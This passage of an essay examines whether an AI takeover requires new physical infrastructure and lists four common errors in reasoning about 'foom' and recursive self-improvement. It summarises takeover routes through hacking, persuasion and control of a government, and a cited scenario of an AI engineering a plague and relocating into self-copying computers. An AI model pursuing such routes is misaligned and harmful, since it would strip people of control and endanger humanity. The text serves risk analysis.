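### Does a takeover need factories?

Researchers at Forethought point out that many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion could bring a takeover sooner. An AI that depends on people to run power stations and replace broken chips has a strong reason to keep those people alive and working.

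But an AI can take control of people without being able to replace them. Christiano lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons among the advantages AI might have. Hacking, politics and persuasion need no new factories. An AI that controlled a government could rely on the existing workforce to keep the electricity on, much as human rulers do.

Driving humanity extinct and surviving afterwards is harder. In Cotra's example, an AI could easily make a plague to kill everyone and also move itself into tiny self-copying computers that needed no human help. Soares and Bensinger's nanotechnology example makes a similar assumption, so it requires a very fast physical build-out, though not self-improvement. An AI that didn't care about its own survival would not need to replace people, but the power would then fail, and few goals would be easier to achieve without power.

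Slow construction is therefore a good reason to expect machines to keep needing people for some years, but a much weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge.

### Four common errors

One error is to refute a single claim and dismiss the others too. Showing that several companies will stay level with one another refutes foom in the 2008 sense, but it doesn't refute acceleration or build-out. The mistake usually appears in the conclusion, as in "nanotechnology won't work, so there is nothing to worry about". Similarly, if Naam's figures on real research tasks hold up, they are good evidence against full automation by 2028, but they don't show that robots can't build more robots.

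The opposite error is to accept every part of the foom claim on evidence for one part. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled is evidence of acceleration, but it is not direct evidence about whether one company will leave the others behind or how soon anyone can build a power station. A reader can spot this error by checking whether the evidence covers everything in the conclusion. For example, an argument that uses only coding tests to reach a conclusion about factories is missing some steps.

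People also change the definition of foom partway through an argument. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a loop in which each AI designs a better successor, then illustrates it with Yudkowsky's 2008 definition. But Yudkowsky's foom is also local and produces decades' worth of technology, and the loop alone implies neither. Transformer's scenario moves from AI that automates its own software research to AI that does most digital and physical work. Each step might happen, but evidence for the first isn't evidence for the later ones. It helps to write down what the speaker means by foom at the start and check whether they still mean the same thing at the end.

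The last error is to treat a model's asymptote as a forecast. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months of full automation. The same equation makes progress infinite after about 19 months, but it leaves out everything that would slow research down at such speeds. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a milder form of the mistake, in which people acknowledge these frictions but treat them as secondary. An exact date for the singularity is a warning sign if the calculation includes no minimum time for a training run.
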